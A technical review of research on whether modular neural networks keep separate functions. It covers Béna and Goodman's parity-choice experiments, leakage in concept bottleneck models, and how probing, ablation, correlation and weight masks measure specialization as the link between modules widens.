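Béna and Goodman found the strongest separation between modules' functions at the narrowest links, even though a single noiseless connection has room for the whole digit. If training filled every link to capacity, narrowing it to one such connection would not separate the functions at all. The two researchers measured what the modules held, not how many bits crossed the link, so any explanation is an inference from how such networks learn.

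One likely reason is that a digit encoded as a single number is hard to decode. A tanh unit's output either only rises or only falls as the incoming signal increases, so one unit can separate high values from low ones, which is all that parity requires. Telling ten levels apart takes nine thresholds, and the receiving module would have to use several of its 25 units for this while also recognizing its own digit. The sending module would have to give each of the ten digits its own precise level, even though its activity for the same digit varies with handwriting.

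The link also limits the error signal passed back during training. Béna and Goodman note that with separate readouts, the error reaches the module that didn't give the answer only through the link's weights. If the link has one connection, all the error signal that module uses to learn what to send passes through one weight.

Both difficulties shrink as the link gets wider. With ten connections, the sending module could give each digit its own connection, a format that is easy to learn and read. If this is right, the number of connections matters mostly because it determines how simple a format the modules can use, and less because it limits how many bits they can send. The protection would then be fragile, since a module with spare units or longer training might learn the harder format.

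### Leakage through units with a named job

In concept bottleneck models, training can exploit spare capacity in a very narrow layer. These models are classifiers designed so that people can follow their reasoning. One part of the network predicts a set of named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, usually with one unit per concept. Another part, the head, predicts the label, such as the species, from those units alone. The concept layer is therefore a one-way link meant to carry only the named concepts. Leakage occurs when its units also carry other information.

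Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with digits and parity in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one unit to detect a 4 and another to detect a 5, on images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both units was therefore always "no", which carries no information about parity. They then froze the units and trained a second network to predict parity from the two probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each probability depends on how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5, so it still varies with the shape of the digit.

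An accuracy of 69% implies that the two units carry at least 0.11 bits about parity, which is little for continuous units. But these units were trained without the parity task, so nothing in their training rewarded leakage. The result was very different when Mahinpei and colleagues trained all the parts together and left out a concept that the task needed. The label depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, and the model had units for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two units had also learned to carry information about the third number. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't stop the leakage.

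For two modules, this suggests that how well a narrow link protects each module's function depends heavily on what the task rewards. When one module always has to answer, the other will probably learn to send it the whole digit over any link with enough capacity.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) turned leakage into a score in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For each concept they calculate

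I(ĉ; y) / H(y) − I(c; y) / H(y)

where c is the true concept, ĉ is the unit's prediction, y is the label and H(y) is the label's total uncertainty in bits. A positive result means the unit carries more information about the label than the concept itself does, and they count negative results as zero. A companion score measures the extra information that the units carry about one another.

Leakage doesn't always show up in accuracy. Parisini and colleagues compared two models with nearly equal accuracy (99.3% and 99.5% on concepts, 99.0% and 99.1% on labels). When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, while the other fell about 30 percentage points short. That model's head had been relying on information that the true concepts didn't contain.

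Leakage was greater when the concept set was incomplete or the head was too simple for the task. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities. Putting more weight on predicting the concepts correctly during training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

Their scores did stay near zero for "hard" models, which round each concept to yes or no and train the concept units separately from the head. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) holds that binary concepts still leak, though less, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no units captured a surprising amount about the images. These findings are compatible because rounding limits each unit to 1 bit but doesn't determine what that bit represents. Separate training removes the incentive to encode something else in it, but requires labels for the intended message. A designer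 could supply those labels for parity, but many tasks have no obvious label for what one module should send another.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model that sends only the named concepts will be inaccurate. It proposes allowing some leakage but training the model to still predict well when a person replaces all its concepts with the true ones. Similarly, if a designer underestimates what two modules need to exchange, strictly limiting them to the specified message reduces accuracy.

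Recent tests suggest that continuous signals remain the main weakness. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained models on concept labels shuffled among the images, so the labels carried no information about the image or the answer. A model that still classifies well after this retraining must be getting information through leakage. The paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage, while an older design leaked strongly because its head read continuous activations.

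A design can also score low because information can bypass its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' label score to four designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and the leakiest design scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the label directly from the image.

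## Measuring whether modules have kept their own functions

Accuracy on the whole task doesn't measure whether two modules have kept their functions separate, so researchers have to examine the modules themselves after training. No single test covers all four criteria from the study of mind. In the final version of their study, Béna and Goodman probe each module to see whether it does only its own sub-task, silence modules to test separate modifiability, and correlate a module's states to test domain specificity. The 2021 version uses weight masks instead of silencing.

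### Reading digits from a frozen module

A probe is a small classifier trained on another network's activity. The researcher trains the two-module network on the whole task, freezes its weights and records one module's activity over many pairs of images. The researcher then trains one probe to predict the first digit from that activity and another to predict the second. Repeating this for the other module gives four accuracies. If the functions are separate, probes can predict each module's own digit from its activity but do little better than chance on the other digit.

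Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the simplest possible probe, so that a success reflects the network's activity and not the probe's own abilities. Others want the most powerful one available, because a weak probe underestimates the information present. A powerful probe is the better test of whether the link has kept the other digit out, while a simple one shows whether the module holds that digit in a form its other units could easily use. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), failure with a linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the place where the researcher looked.

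A successful probe can mislead too, because activity may contain information left over from earlier processing that the network never uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Saha and colleagues studied networks that had to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. For each property, they identified the single pattern of activity that best predicted it. These patterns explained about three quarters of the variation in motion and in colour, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the networks didn't depend on either pattern to answer.

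### Why an untrained network can pass the test

For the 2021 version, Béna and Goodman considered freezing each module and retraining its whole readout to name a digit. This worked very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained, so it could not be used to tell what the module had learned. Each of the 100 units adds up the image's pixels with its own random weights. Two images of a 7 produce similar sums because they share many dark pixels, so the readout can learn to recognize a 7 from the pattern across all 100 units without any training of the module.

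To fix this, they built a layer of only 5 units between each module and its readout. They trained the network with this output bottleneck in place, froze it, and retrained only the connections from the 5 units to the ten possible answers. That leaves 60 numbers to adjust (50 weights and 10 constants), compared with 1,010 for a readout from all 100 units. Five units can represent which digit the module has recognized, but little of the image itself.

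The bottleneck makes the probe more meaningful, but the probe can then miss information that a module uses internally and doesn't pass towards its readout. The bottleneck also alters the network under test, since networks with an output bottleneck were more specialized overall in the 2025 version. A researcher who doesn't want to alter the network can use an ordinary probe with controls instead.

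The obvious control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) did this with a network that designs molecules. On drug-likeness, probes scored 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one, and the scores differed by no more than 0.036 on any property. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so the probes were insensitive to what training had achieved. In the two-module case, the untrained copy needs a link of the same width, because even a link with random weights carries some information about the other digit.

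Another control, which Hewitt and Liang introduced, is to train the probe on shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared probes of the same size, given the same amount of training, on a parity task. Accuracy was at least 99.97% with the real labels, but with shuffled labels it averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, which is chance level. This result rules out the possibility that the probe can fit any labels. It doesn't rule out the problem with random modules, whose activity does differ from digit to digit, so a study needs both controls.

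### From four accuracies to one score

The final version of the study combines the accuracies as follows. M(m, k) is the accuracy of naming digit k from module m, and b is the base value, 0.1 for guessing among ten digits.

R(m, k) = (M(m, k) − b) / (1 − b)

F(m) = R(m, first digit) − R(m, second digit)

F = |F(first module) − F(second module)| / 2

R rescales each accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and perfect accuracy stays at 1. F(m) is 1 for a module that holds only the first digit and −1 for a module that holds only the second. The network's score, F, is 1 when each module holds a different digit and nothing else.

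Even an ideal solution to the parity-choice task scores less than 1. A probe can always identify a module's own digit, so R for that digit is 1. Each module also receives the other digit's parity, which lets a probe guess that digit correctly 20% of the time, so R for the other digit is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.111. F(m) is 0.889 for the first module and −0.889 for the second, and the network scores 0.889. If only one module receives a parity bit, the score is (1 + 0.889) / 2 = 0.944. A score near 0.89 may therefore mean that the modules are as separate as the task allows when each receives the other's parity.

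A study should report all four accuracies because they can distinguish between networks that have the same final score. In the one-way version of the modulo-10 sum, the sender holds only its own digit and scores 1, while the receiver holds both digits and scores 0, so the network scores 0.5. A network would also score 0.5 if each module could identify the other's digit 55% of the time, although neither module would have kept its function fully separate.

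The base value, b, also has to account for how well one digit predicts the other without any message between the modules. Suppose the two digits match in half of all pairs and are independent in the rest. Repeating a module's own digit would then give the other digit 55% of the time, even with no link. With b = 0.1, two unlinked modules would therefore score only 0.5. Training and probing a network with no link gives a better base value for data like these.

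The 2021 version scored each module differently, dividing the difference between its two results by their sum:

(own digit − other digit) / (own digit + other digit)

This formula doesn't subtract chance, so the two versions' scores aren't interchangeable. For two modules with equal accuracies, they compare like this:

| Accuracy on own digit | Accuracy on the other digit | 2021 formula | 2025 formula |
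|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The older formula gives a higher score to modules that barely recognize their own digit (30%) than to modules that recognize their own digit well (90%) and the other digit less well (50%). The newer formula reverses that order. Both formulas give 0 to modules that do equally well on the two digits, whether they recognize both or neither. Béna and Goodman knew this in 2021 and checked the raw results to make sure the zeros didn't come from modules that recognized neither digit.

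The 2021 task also left out some pairs of digits. As a result, a module's own digit and the other digit's parity leave only four possible values for the other digit. The best guess is therefore right 25% of the time, and the ideal solution scores 0.60 under the 2021 formula.

### Silencing a module

Unlike probing, which shows what a module holds, ablation shows what is lost without it. Béna and Goodman freeze the trained network and train a new shared readout to identify the digits from both modules' combined activity. They then set one module's activity to zero and measure how much accuracy falls for each digit. If the modules' functions are separate, silencing the first module makes the first digit unreadable and leaves the second digit intact. This loss in accuracy replaces M in the formulas above. The paper again gives chance accuracy as the base value, although a loss already starts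 from zero, so anyone repeating the test should state exactly how they rescaled the loss.

The ablation result depends on which module the new readout learned to take each digit from. In the one-way sum, the sender's digit is present in both modules. If the readout learned to take that digit from the sender, ablation gives a score of 1, indicating perfect separation, and misses the receiver's copy. If it learned to take both digits from the receiver, silencing the sender has no effect, silencing the receiver destroys both digits, and the score is 0. Probing gives the same network 0.5 in either case. Retraining the readout after each removal would expose the copy, but would also turn the test into a probe of the remaining module.

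A stricter version silences part of the network at every time step while it runs, so the rest has to work without its messages. Saha and colleagues do this with patterns of activity and score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

index = smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss (or 0 if this is negative)

The intended loss is the performance drop on the task the removed part is supposed to serve, and the unintended loss is the drop on the other task. Because the index uses the weaker of the two intended effects and the worse of the two side effects, one well-separated part can't make up for a badly separated one. If applied to two modules, the index would not give a one-sided separation half the maximum score, whereas F does.

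Their search for patterns is flexible, so they also tested whether it could find a dissociation anywhere. On the motion and colour task, the learned patterns scored 0.261 on average. Random patterns with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and patterns learned from shuffled targets scored 0.010. Pairs of tasks that share most of their computation never scored above about 0.05.

Ablation also needs a comparison. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun divided a layer of an image classifier into four groups of units and assigned each image class to the group that was most often the most active for it. They then removed each group and compared the damage to its own classes with the damage to the others.

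| Training | Loss on own classes (points) | Loss on other classes (points) | Gap | Information about the class (bits, of at most 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 0.05 |
| Weights forced into clusters | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 0.07 |
| Groups compete for each image | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 0.94 |

An ordinary network, in which nothing encouraged the groups to specialize, shows almost the same gap as the network trained for competition. This is probably because the researchers chose each class's group by its activity, and removing the most active group does the most damage. The last column is the mutual information between an image's class and the group that responds most strongly to the image. By that measure, only competition produced much specialization, and clustering the wiring hardly helped.

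### Comparing activity without a probe

The correlation measure requires no new training. Béna and Goodman take pairs of examples in which one digit is the same and the other can vary, and correlate the module's activity on the two examples. Averaging over many pairs gives M(m, k) for the fixed digit. The base value is the average correlation over all pairs, with neither digit fixed. If a module responds only to the first digit, its activity is similar whenever that digit is the same, and fixing the second digit doesn't change the average correlation.

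Measuring correlation doesn't require training a probe, so the result doesn't depend on a probe's size or learning rate. But correlation mostly reflects whatever drives the largest share of a module's activity. If 24 of 25 units follow the module's own digit and one follows the other digit, the module will look almost perfectly specialized, even though a probe may be able to read the other digit from that one unit.

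Activity can also suggest specialization that ablation fails to confirm. Saha and colleagues measure a single unit's specialization by taking the difference between the variances of its activity during two tasks and dividing it by their sum. In their tanh network, 30% of the units varied mostly with one task, even though removing units had produced no double dissociation, because the side effects of removal outweighed the intended effects.

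*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) comes closer to measuring function. It measures how differently two groups of units correlate with a network's two outputs, and reports this difference separately from the modularity of the wiring. The measure suits networks with one output per sub-task, unlike the parity-choice network.

### Where the useful weights lie

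In 2021, Béna and Goodman also looked for the weights that each sub-task needs. They froze the trained network's weights, gave each one a score, and trained the scores so that the network named one digit as well as possible using only the 5% of weights with the highest scores. The measure M(m, k) is the share of the weights kept for digit k that lie in module m. The functions are separate if all the weights kept for the first digit are in the first module and all those kept for the second digit are in the second module.

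A mask can create a function as well as find an existing one, because choosing the right subset of random weights can produce a working network. Béna and Goodman therefore confirmed that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on untrained ones. They also left the input weights, which connect each digit to only one module, out of the mask.

The 5% was chosen because it was the largest share for which all the kept weights lay in the correct module at the narrowest link, so the measure gives a perfect score at that width by design. It can show separation declining as the link widens, but it can't show that one connection separates the functions completely. This may be one reason its scores begin to change at a different width from those of the other measures.

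Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used masks to search ordinary, undivided networks for functional modules. Their method penalizes every weight it keeps, so the number of weights kept can differ between functions. They also deleted the weights a mask had kept and tested what the network could still do. In one task, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, with different input and output units for each pair. After they deleted the weights for the first pair, a recurrent network's accuracy fell to 2% on that pair and stayed at 100% on the second. In a feedforward network, the figures were 20% and 94%.

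The network had learned the same operation twice, in separate weights, although nothing in its architecture separated them. When it instead had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers and fewer in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves than on how similar the functions are. For two modules that each see one digit, this suggests that separate inputs help keep their functions separate, whatever the width of the link. However, the two additions never needed to exchange information, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have stayed separate if they had.

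### When functions don't follow the wiring

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided trained image classifiers into groups of units, using either the weights between units or the correlations in their activity, and then tested whether the groups had functions. They removed each group and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. This control matters because removing any large group does damage.

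More groups than expected were unusually important, although the typical group was often no more important than a random one. The groups also tended to respond to common features of images. But they were almost never specific to a class, and removing one often affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper et al., 2022) describes image classifiers as often both highly clustered and locally specialized. That description is compatible with these results if "specialized" means that a group does some identifiable part of the work. The results don't show that a group does a sub-task a designer would have named in advance.

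Training a network to form clusters that interact little does not ensure that each cluster has its own function. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks this way in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, and the clusters did not reliably specialize more than those of ordinary networks.

One explanation is that Q counts only direct connections, while signals travel along paths of several steps. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that modular wiring gives modular function only if these longer paths also stay within modules. Suppose a single one-way connection runs from one 25-unit module to another. A signal that crosses it reaches one unit at first and all 25 a step later. But there is only one three-step path from most units in the first module to most units in the second, compared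 with 625 between two units in the same module. Counting such paths could show how quickly a connection mixes the modules, but it can't replace a probe because it doesn't measure what the signals mean.

Grouping units by what drives them can also give different groups from grouping them by what they affect. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange and colleagues grouped units by the input information they carry and again by their influence on later layers, and found little agreement between the two groupings. A similar mismatch can arise between two modules. When separate readouts let one module take over most decisions, the other still supplies context. Every measure based on digits counts this division of labour as a loss of specialization. Counting how often each module gives the answer would reveal the takeover, because in the ideal solution each answers half the time.

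## What happens as the link between two modules is widened

Béna and Goodman trained networks on the parity-choice task, with one digit for each module and separate readouts that compete to answer. They varied the link between modules from one connection in each direction to every possible connection, and measured how specialized each module was in its own digit after training. They ran the experiment in two versions, with modules of different sizes and partly different measures of separation.

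Because the inputs are separate, a module can receive information about the other digit's image only through the link. With no link, separation would be complete if each module recognized its own digit. The sweep therefore shows how quickly a network loses that separation as the link widens.

### Modules of 100 units

In the 2021 version, Béna and Goodman gave each module 100 units and showed the digits for five time steps. Modules of this size have 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Two measures of separation, probing through an output bottleneck and correlating a module's states, began to rise only when p fell below 0.01 (Q above 0.49), or about 100 connections in each direction. The weight-mask measure rose gradually across the whole range, but not substantially until p fell below about 0.11, or 1,100 connections.

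Both measures could be right despite the elevenfold gap between their thresholds. A probe tests whether a module holds information about the other module's digit, while a mask locates the weights most useful for recognizing that digit. Each image enters through one module, so the best weights for recognizing its digit may stay in that module even at link widths well above the one where the result starts to reach the other module. The lower threshold is the relevant one for a designer who wants each module to hold little information about the other's sub-task.

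As the link widened during the sweep, the learning rate for its weights also fell from 0.1 to 0.01, and the random walk in the rewiring algorithm shrank to zero. These changes probably don't explain the result, since a higher learning rate should help a narrow link learn to carry more, which would reduce separation. But training lasted only five passes through the data (seven with the output bottleneck), and a narrow link might have carried more after longer training.

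### Modules of 25 units

The final version used modules of 25 units so that the networks would have little spare capacity. Separation was still weak at Q above 0.4, which for this size means fewer than about 69 connections in each direction. It rose sharply only near the maximum Q, whether measured by probing, ablation or correlation.

| Units per module | Connections in each direction | Q | Separation |
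|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,760 | 0.35 | little or none |
| 100 | about 1,100 | 0.40 | weight-mask score starts to rise substantially |
| 100 | about 100 | 0.49 | probe and correlation scores start to rise |
| 25 | about 69 | 0.40 | weak on all three measures |
| 25 | 1 | 0.498 | strongest, after a sharp rise |

The threshold could be a fraction of the possible connections or a fixed number of them. Modules of 25 units should start to separate at about 6 connections if it is a fraction, and at about 100 if it is a fixed number. The two sweeps alone can't settle this, because their scores differ and "weak" is imprecise. When Béna and Goodman later varied module size as well, they identified the number of connections as the main factor for modules with separate inputs.

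The published curves are averages with standard-error bands. The bands show how precisely the experiment estimates the average, and they narrow as researchers train more networks. They don't show how much individual networks differ, which matters more to someone building only one.

### What the accuracy curve implies

Accuracy rose with p throughout the final version's sweep. In the supplement to Béna and Goodman's October 2024 preprint, accuracy is about 60% for the narrowest links and rises from there without saturating. (The text mentions 10 random starts for each width, but the caption mentions 5.) Béna and Goodman describe 60% as slightly above chance and take it as a sign that the task is not trivial for networks of this size.

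Chance is far above 10% here, because the network has to choose between two digits that its modules may already have recognized. Suppose both modules recognize their digits perfectly and all 100 pairs are equally common. Picking a module at random gives the right answer for half of the 90 unequal pairs and all 10 equal pairs, or 55% overall. Always using the module that the rule favours gives 60%, because the equal pairs add 10 points to its 50%. Comparing well-chosen confidences from the two modules could give 80% with no link between them.

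An accuracy of 60% is therefore very weak evidence that a single connection transmits parity. The modules may have misclassified some digits, which would mean the networks were slightly better at selecting the right one than these figures suggest, but they still did much worse than unlinked modules could in principle. So the strongest separation in the final version comes from networks that largely failed at the task. Their modules did keep separate functions, but removing the link could have achieved the same result.

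The 2021 version is better evidence that a network can perform well while its modules keep separate functions. Béna and Goodman checked that every trained model performed well, and they credit Deep-R with a large improvement at the narrowest links. The baseline for those links is the 75% that unlinked modules could reach.

The final version attributes the rise in accuracy to the extra parameters, but these can explain only a small part of it. With images of 784 pixels, the two modules have 39,200 input weights between them, plus 1,250 recurrent weights. A full link adds another 1,250, an increase of about 3%. It seems more likely that accuracy rises because the added weights give each module better access to the other digit. If so, the same change that raises accuracy also reduces the modules' separation, and the practical question is whether accuracy rises first.

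### How the other digit gets through

According to Béna and Goodman, when the inputs are separate, collapse comes only from information leaking through the link. A wider link can carry more information about a digit than the parity the task requires, and in a form the receiving module can read more easily.

The competition between readouts favors modules that use the extra information. In the supplement, Béna and Goodman tracked which module answered over about 30 passes through the training data, at link widths of p = 0.0016, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The wider the link, the more the networks came to rely on one module for their answers.

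A module that always answers has to be able to name both digits, because the other module's digit is often the correct one. A very narrow link can't transmit that digit reliably, so the network does better when the other module answers. With a wide link, one module can get both digits and answer every time. Winning the competition to answer may then make a module more likely to win again, since only the module that answered receives the error signal directly and so gets better at naming both digits. This feedback is plausible given the training scheme, but the tracking experiment doesn't isolate it.

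However, a takeover can't explain the lowest separation scores. If one module held information about both digits and the other only about its own, the network would still score 0.5 on the final version's scale. A score near zero means either that information about the second digit has also reached the module that rarely answers, or that neither module holds much information about either digit.

### How the claim changed

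The 2021 title, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, presents the result positively. Béna and Goodman wrote that imposing structural modularity was enough to induce functional modularity, provided the structural modularity was extreme. They advised designers who want separate functions to make the link extremely narrow or, perhaps better, to use another method.

By September 2023 the study had its present title, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. In that revision's abstract, Béna and Goodman reported that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialization, except at extreme levels. In the final abstract, they kept the general claim but dropped the exception, and listed conditions under which specialization emerges, such as separable inputs and tight limits on resources.

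In both versions, separation was low at moderate widths and rose steeply at the narrow end. But the later experiments covered more kinds of network, including some in which both modules receive both digits. In those networks, a narrow link can't keep a module from learning the other digit, because the module already has the image. The 2021 claim that a narrow link is sufficient for separation held only for the design in which Béna and Goodman first tested it.

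The claim that modular wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions is also much easier to support, because it needs only one good counterexample, such as a network with Q of 0.4 and weak separation. Researchers would need to test many tasks and architectures to show that a particular width does produce separation. The counterexample is also a reason for neuroscientists to be cautious about inferring separate functions from a wiring diagram.

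### Separation during a single run

The results so far give one separation score for each trained network. Béna and Goodman also probed the modules at every time step, using networks with separate inputs, a shared readout, and 1, 10 or 100 connections between the modules. They plotted a score for each module, F(m), which is 1 if the module holds information about only the first digit and −1 if it holds information about only the second.

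When the images stayed constant, separation in networks with wide links dropped only once, at whichever step communication started, so the messages rather than the passage of time caused the loss. Later messages could help a module only by sparing it from having to remember what it had already received.

To make later messages useful, Béna and Goodman added fresh noise, made of fragments of other digits, to the images at each step. Their example code picks five images from the same training batch, keeps each pixel with a probability of one in five, averages the results and blends this average with the true image. By default, the true image has a weight of 0.1, while a single surviving pixel from another image has a weight of 0.9 / 5 = 0.18. A stray pixel can therefore be almost twice as bright as a real one, so a module has to combine several steps to identify its digit reliably. With this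 noise, separation in widely linked networks kept falling, especially when the inputs were noisier, as the link passed on some of each step's new evidence.

In a third experiment, both inputs began as pure noise. Each digit appeared at its own random time step, never the first or the last, and then stayed on. The modules communicated throughout. At first neither module favoured either digit. When the first module's digit appeared, both modules began to specialize in it. When the second module's digit appeared, each module moved towards its own digit, but this separation later declined. Denser links sped up both the second module's early move towards the wrong digit and the final decline.

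Before either digit appears, a score of zero means that a module has no information about either one, but late in the run it can mean that the module has information about both.

Béna and Goodman conclude that a static notion of specialization is too simple, and that specialization should be described as a state or a trajectory. Their results do show that a module can't be judged from its activity at one moment. If the probe had read the second module while only the first digit was visible, it would have assigned that module the wrong sub-task.

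Each module may still have a fixed function. Its weights don't change during a run, so it applies the same rule at every step, and only its inputs and stored activity vary. The second module's function, for example, could be to recognize its own image when there is one and to keep whatever arrives over the link. Probing shows what information a module holds, which can change even if its function doesn't. Deciding whether the function changes would require silencing the module at different steps to see which abilities the network loses.

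The measured separation between modules depends on the time step. A link that looks narrow enough after two steps may let too much information through after five, particularly when the inputs are noisy. A designer should probe the modules at every step until the network produces its output, using inputs that change over time as they will in actual use.

### How far the thresholds carry over

Béna and Goodman list several limits on their findings, including the small size of the networks and the simplicity of the tasks. They argue that if a static definition of specialization already fails in such a simple setup, it is unlikely to work for complex systems, which supports their warning about structure. But they also note that the simple setup might prevent specialization that would appear in larger networks, which is a reason not to apply their thresholds to a network of another size.

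Their reliance on Q matters little to a designer, who can count connections instead, but it matters more to neuroscientists. They often compare brains by Q, and another measure of the wiring might track function better.

All the networks learned by supervised training with backpropagation. Béna and Goodman note that other learning methods might give different results. They cite work by Bakhtiari and colleagues in which parallel pathways specialized under self-supervised training, where a network learns by predicting parts of its own input. They add that bandwidth would be very different in spiking networks. A spiking connection either sends a pulse or doesn't, so it carries at most one bit per step, and a link with the same number of connections could carry much less information.

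Perhaps the most important limit is that the task requires a single bit of communication between the modules. In the 2021 version only, Béna and Goodman suggested that this could explain why separation appeared only at extreme sparsity. They proposed a task in which the required communication could be varied, to see whether the curve would shift while keeping its shape. The final version varied the inputs, module sizes and readouts, but kept the parity rule.

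For example, such a test could change the rule so that the correct answer depends on whether the two digits leave the same remainder when divided by 5. Each module would then have to send one of five remainders, which takes 2.32 bits. Two digits share each remainder, so a probe could identify the other digit half the time even if the modules exchanged only what the rule requires. The ideal separation score would fall from 0.889 to 0.556, so the curve would start lower, and the link would probably need to be wider before accuracy rose.

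No independent group seems to have repeated the parity sweep, although Béna and Goodman have released their data and a cleaner version of their code. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* cites their finding that structure alone is insufficient, then tests competition between groups of units. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, networks learned under pressure to reduce the information shared by two groups, and functional specialization developed before structural specialization, so narrow wiring is not the only possible starting point.

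Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*. They trained a network of two 25-unit modules on one task, then on another, and then tested it on the first task again. In each task, the network had to place plants on a circular dial according to the season, and each module received the inputs for one task. The main experiment had no link between the modules. In a further test, they connected the modules at densities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.

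Up to a density of 0.5, the linked modules behaved much like unlinked ones if training began with small weights. Learning the second task interfered less with the first than in an undivided network, and the two tasks' patterns of activity overlapped less as the tasks became less alike. Near full density, the patterns became more entangled. A density of 0.5 is about 312 connections in each direction, several times the width at which Béna and Goodman found only weak separation.

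The two results are compatible because the tasks place different demands on the link. The dial tasks never require the modules to exchange anything, and only one module receives input at a time, so training does little to encourage use of the link, however wide it is. Korte and colleagues also measured interference and the angles between patterns of activity, and a module could score well on both measures while still holding information about the other task. The narrowest link they tested had about 188 connections, so they did not test the range where separation changed most in the parity experiment.

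Korte and colleagues' results on angles seem to conflict with their equations. Under those equations, an unlinked module that receives no input stays inactive, because its recurrent layer has no constant term and its activity resets between trials. The two tasks would then always use different units, and their patterns would be at right angles however similar the tasks were. Yet the paper reports overlapping patterns for similar tasks in unlinked modules. Until someone explains this, the results on interference are safer evidence that a wide link can be harmless when using it would not help with the task.

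## What besides width decides whether functions stay separate

Two networks with equally wide links can differ greatly in how separate their modules stay. To find out why, Béna and Goodman varied the size of the modules, the number of connections between them and the correlation between the two input digits. They did this for three architectures. In the first, each module had its own input and readout. In the second, the modules had separate inputs but shared a readout. In the third, both modules received both digits and shared a readout. The researchers also tested networks with an output bottleneck and networks trained on letters instead of digits.

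The main results are shown as colour maps that each vary two of the three quantities and average over the third. The colour scale is logarithmic and stops at a separation score of 0.01, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 looks as large as a rise from 0.1 to 1. The maps are therefore better evidence of which conditions matter than of how much they matter.

### Which digits each module sees

Functions separated much more strongly when each module had its own input than when the modules shared inputs, because shared inputs already give each module the information a narrow link would block. With shared inputs, module size mattered most, rather than the number of connections. Separation appeared only when the modules were too small for one of them to recognize both digits, and even then it was weaker than with separate inputs. Suppose that recognizing one digit takes 15 units and recognizing both takes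 30. Two modules of 40 units could each recognize both digits, while modules of 10 units couldn't recognize even one. Only sizes between 15 and 30 would push the modules to divide the task. A designer could look for this range by training a single module at several sizes to recognize one digit and then both.

### How the answer leaves the modules

Separate readouts tend to let one module take over the decisions, while a common readout coordinates the two. Béna and Goodman found that this coordination made extreme limits on size and connections less necessary. This may be because a common readout sends the error directly to both modules on every training example, not just to the one that answered, so neither falls behind in learning its own digit. Some of the extra separation may also come from moving communication out of the link and into the readout.

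Béna and Goodman suggest that an output bottleneck increases separation because it stops the output layer from doing recognition work that the modules should do. The sweep shows that the bottleneck helps, but it doesn't test this explanation.

### When the sub-tasks are related

Béna and Goodman made the sub-tasks related by raising the probability that the two digits were equal. High correlation prevented specialization, which they attribute to each digit revealing a lot about the other. Real data often have such correlations. In their example, a picture of a horse is more likely to have a green background and a picture of a car a grey one.

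Part of this effect may come from the measurement, because a probe can guess one digit from the other even when the modules exchange no messages. If the digits match by design in a fraction c of pairs and are independent in the rest, unlinked modules can reach a separation of only 1 − c, or 0.1 when c is 0.9. Training and testing the probe on independently chosen digits would avoid this.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, give another reason to doubt that correlation alone is decisive. They studied networks whose activity can't be negative and whose training penalizes large activities and weights. They found that whether each unit represents a single variable depends mainly on which combinations of the variables' values occur, particularly at the extremes.

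For example, suppose two uncorrelated variables each average zero and can fall as low as −1. A unit that adds them needs a constant large enough to keep its activity from going below zero. If both variables can be −1 at once, that constant must be 2, which adds 2² = 4 to energy use. Two units that each represent one variable need constants of 1, which add 1² + 1² = 2, so separate units use less energy. But if the sum never falls below −1 in the data, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1, which adds 1² = 1, so mixing uses less energy.

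Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea with a network that had to report which region of an image contained a single lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. When they removed extreme combinations of region and position from the training data, units increasingly mixed the two variables. Correlations that kept the full range of combinations caused less mixing, even when they made region and position just as informative about each other as removing the extremes did.

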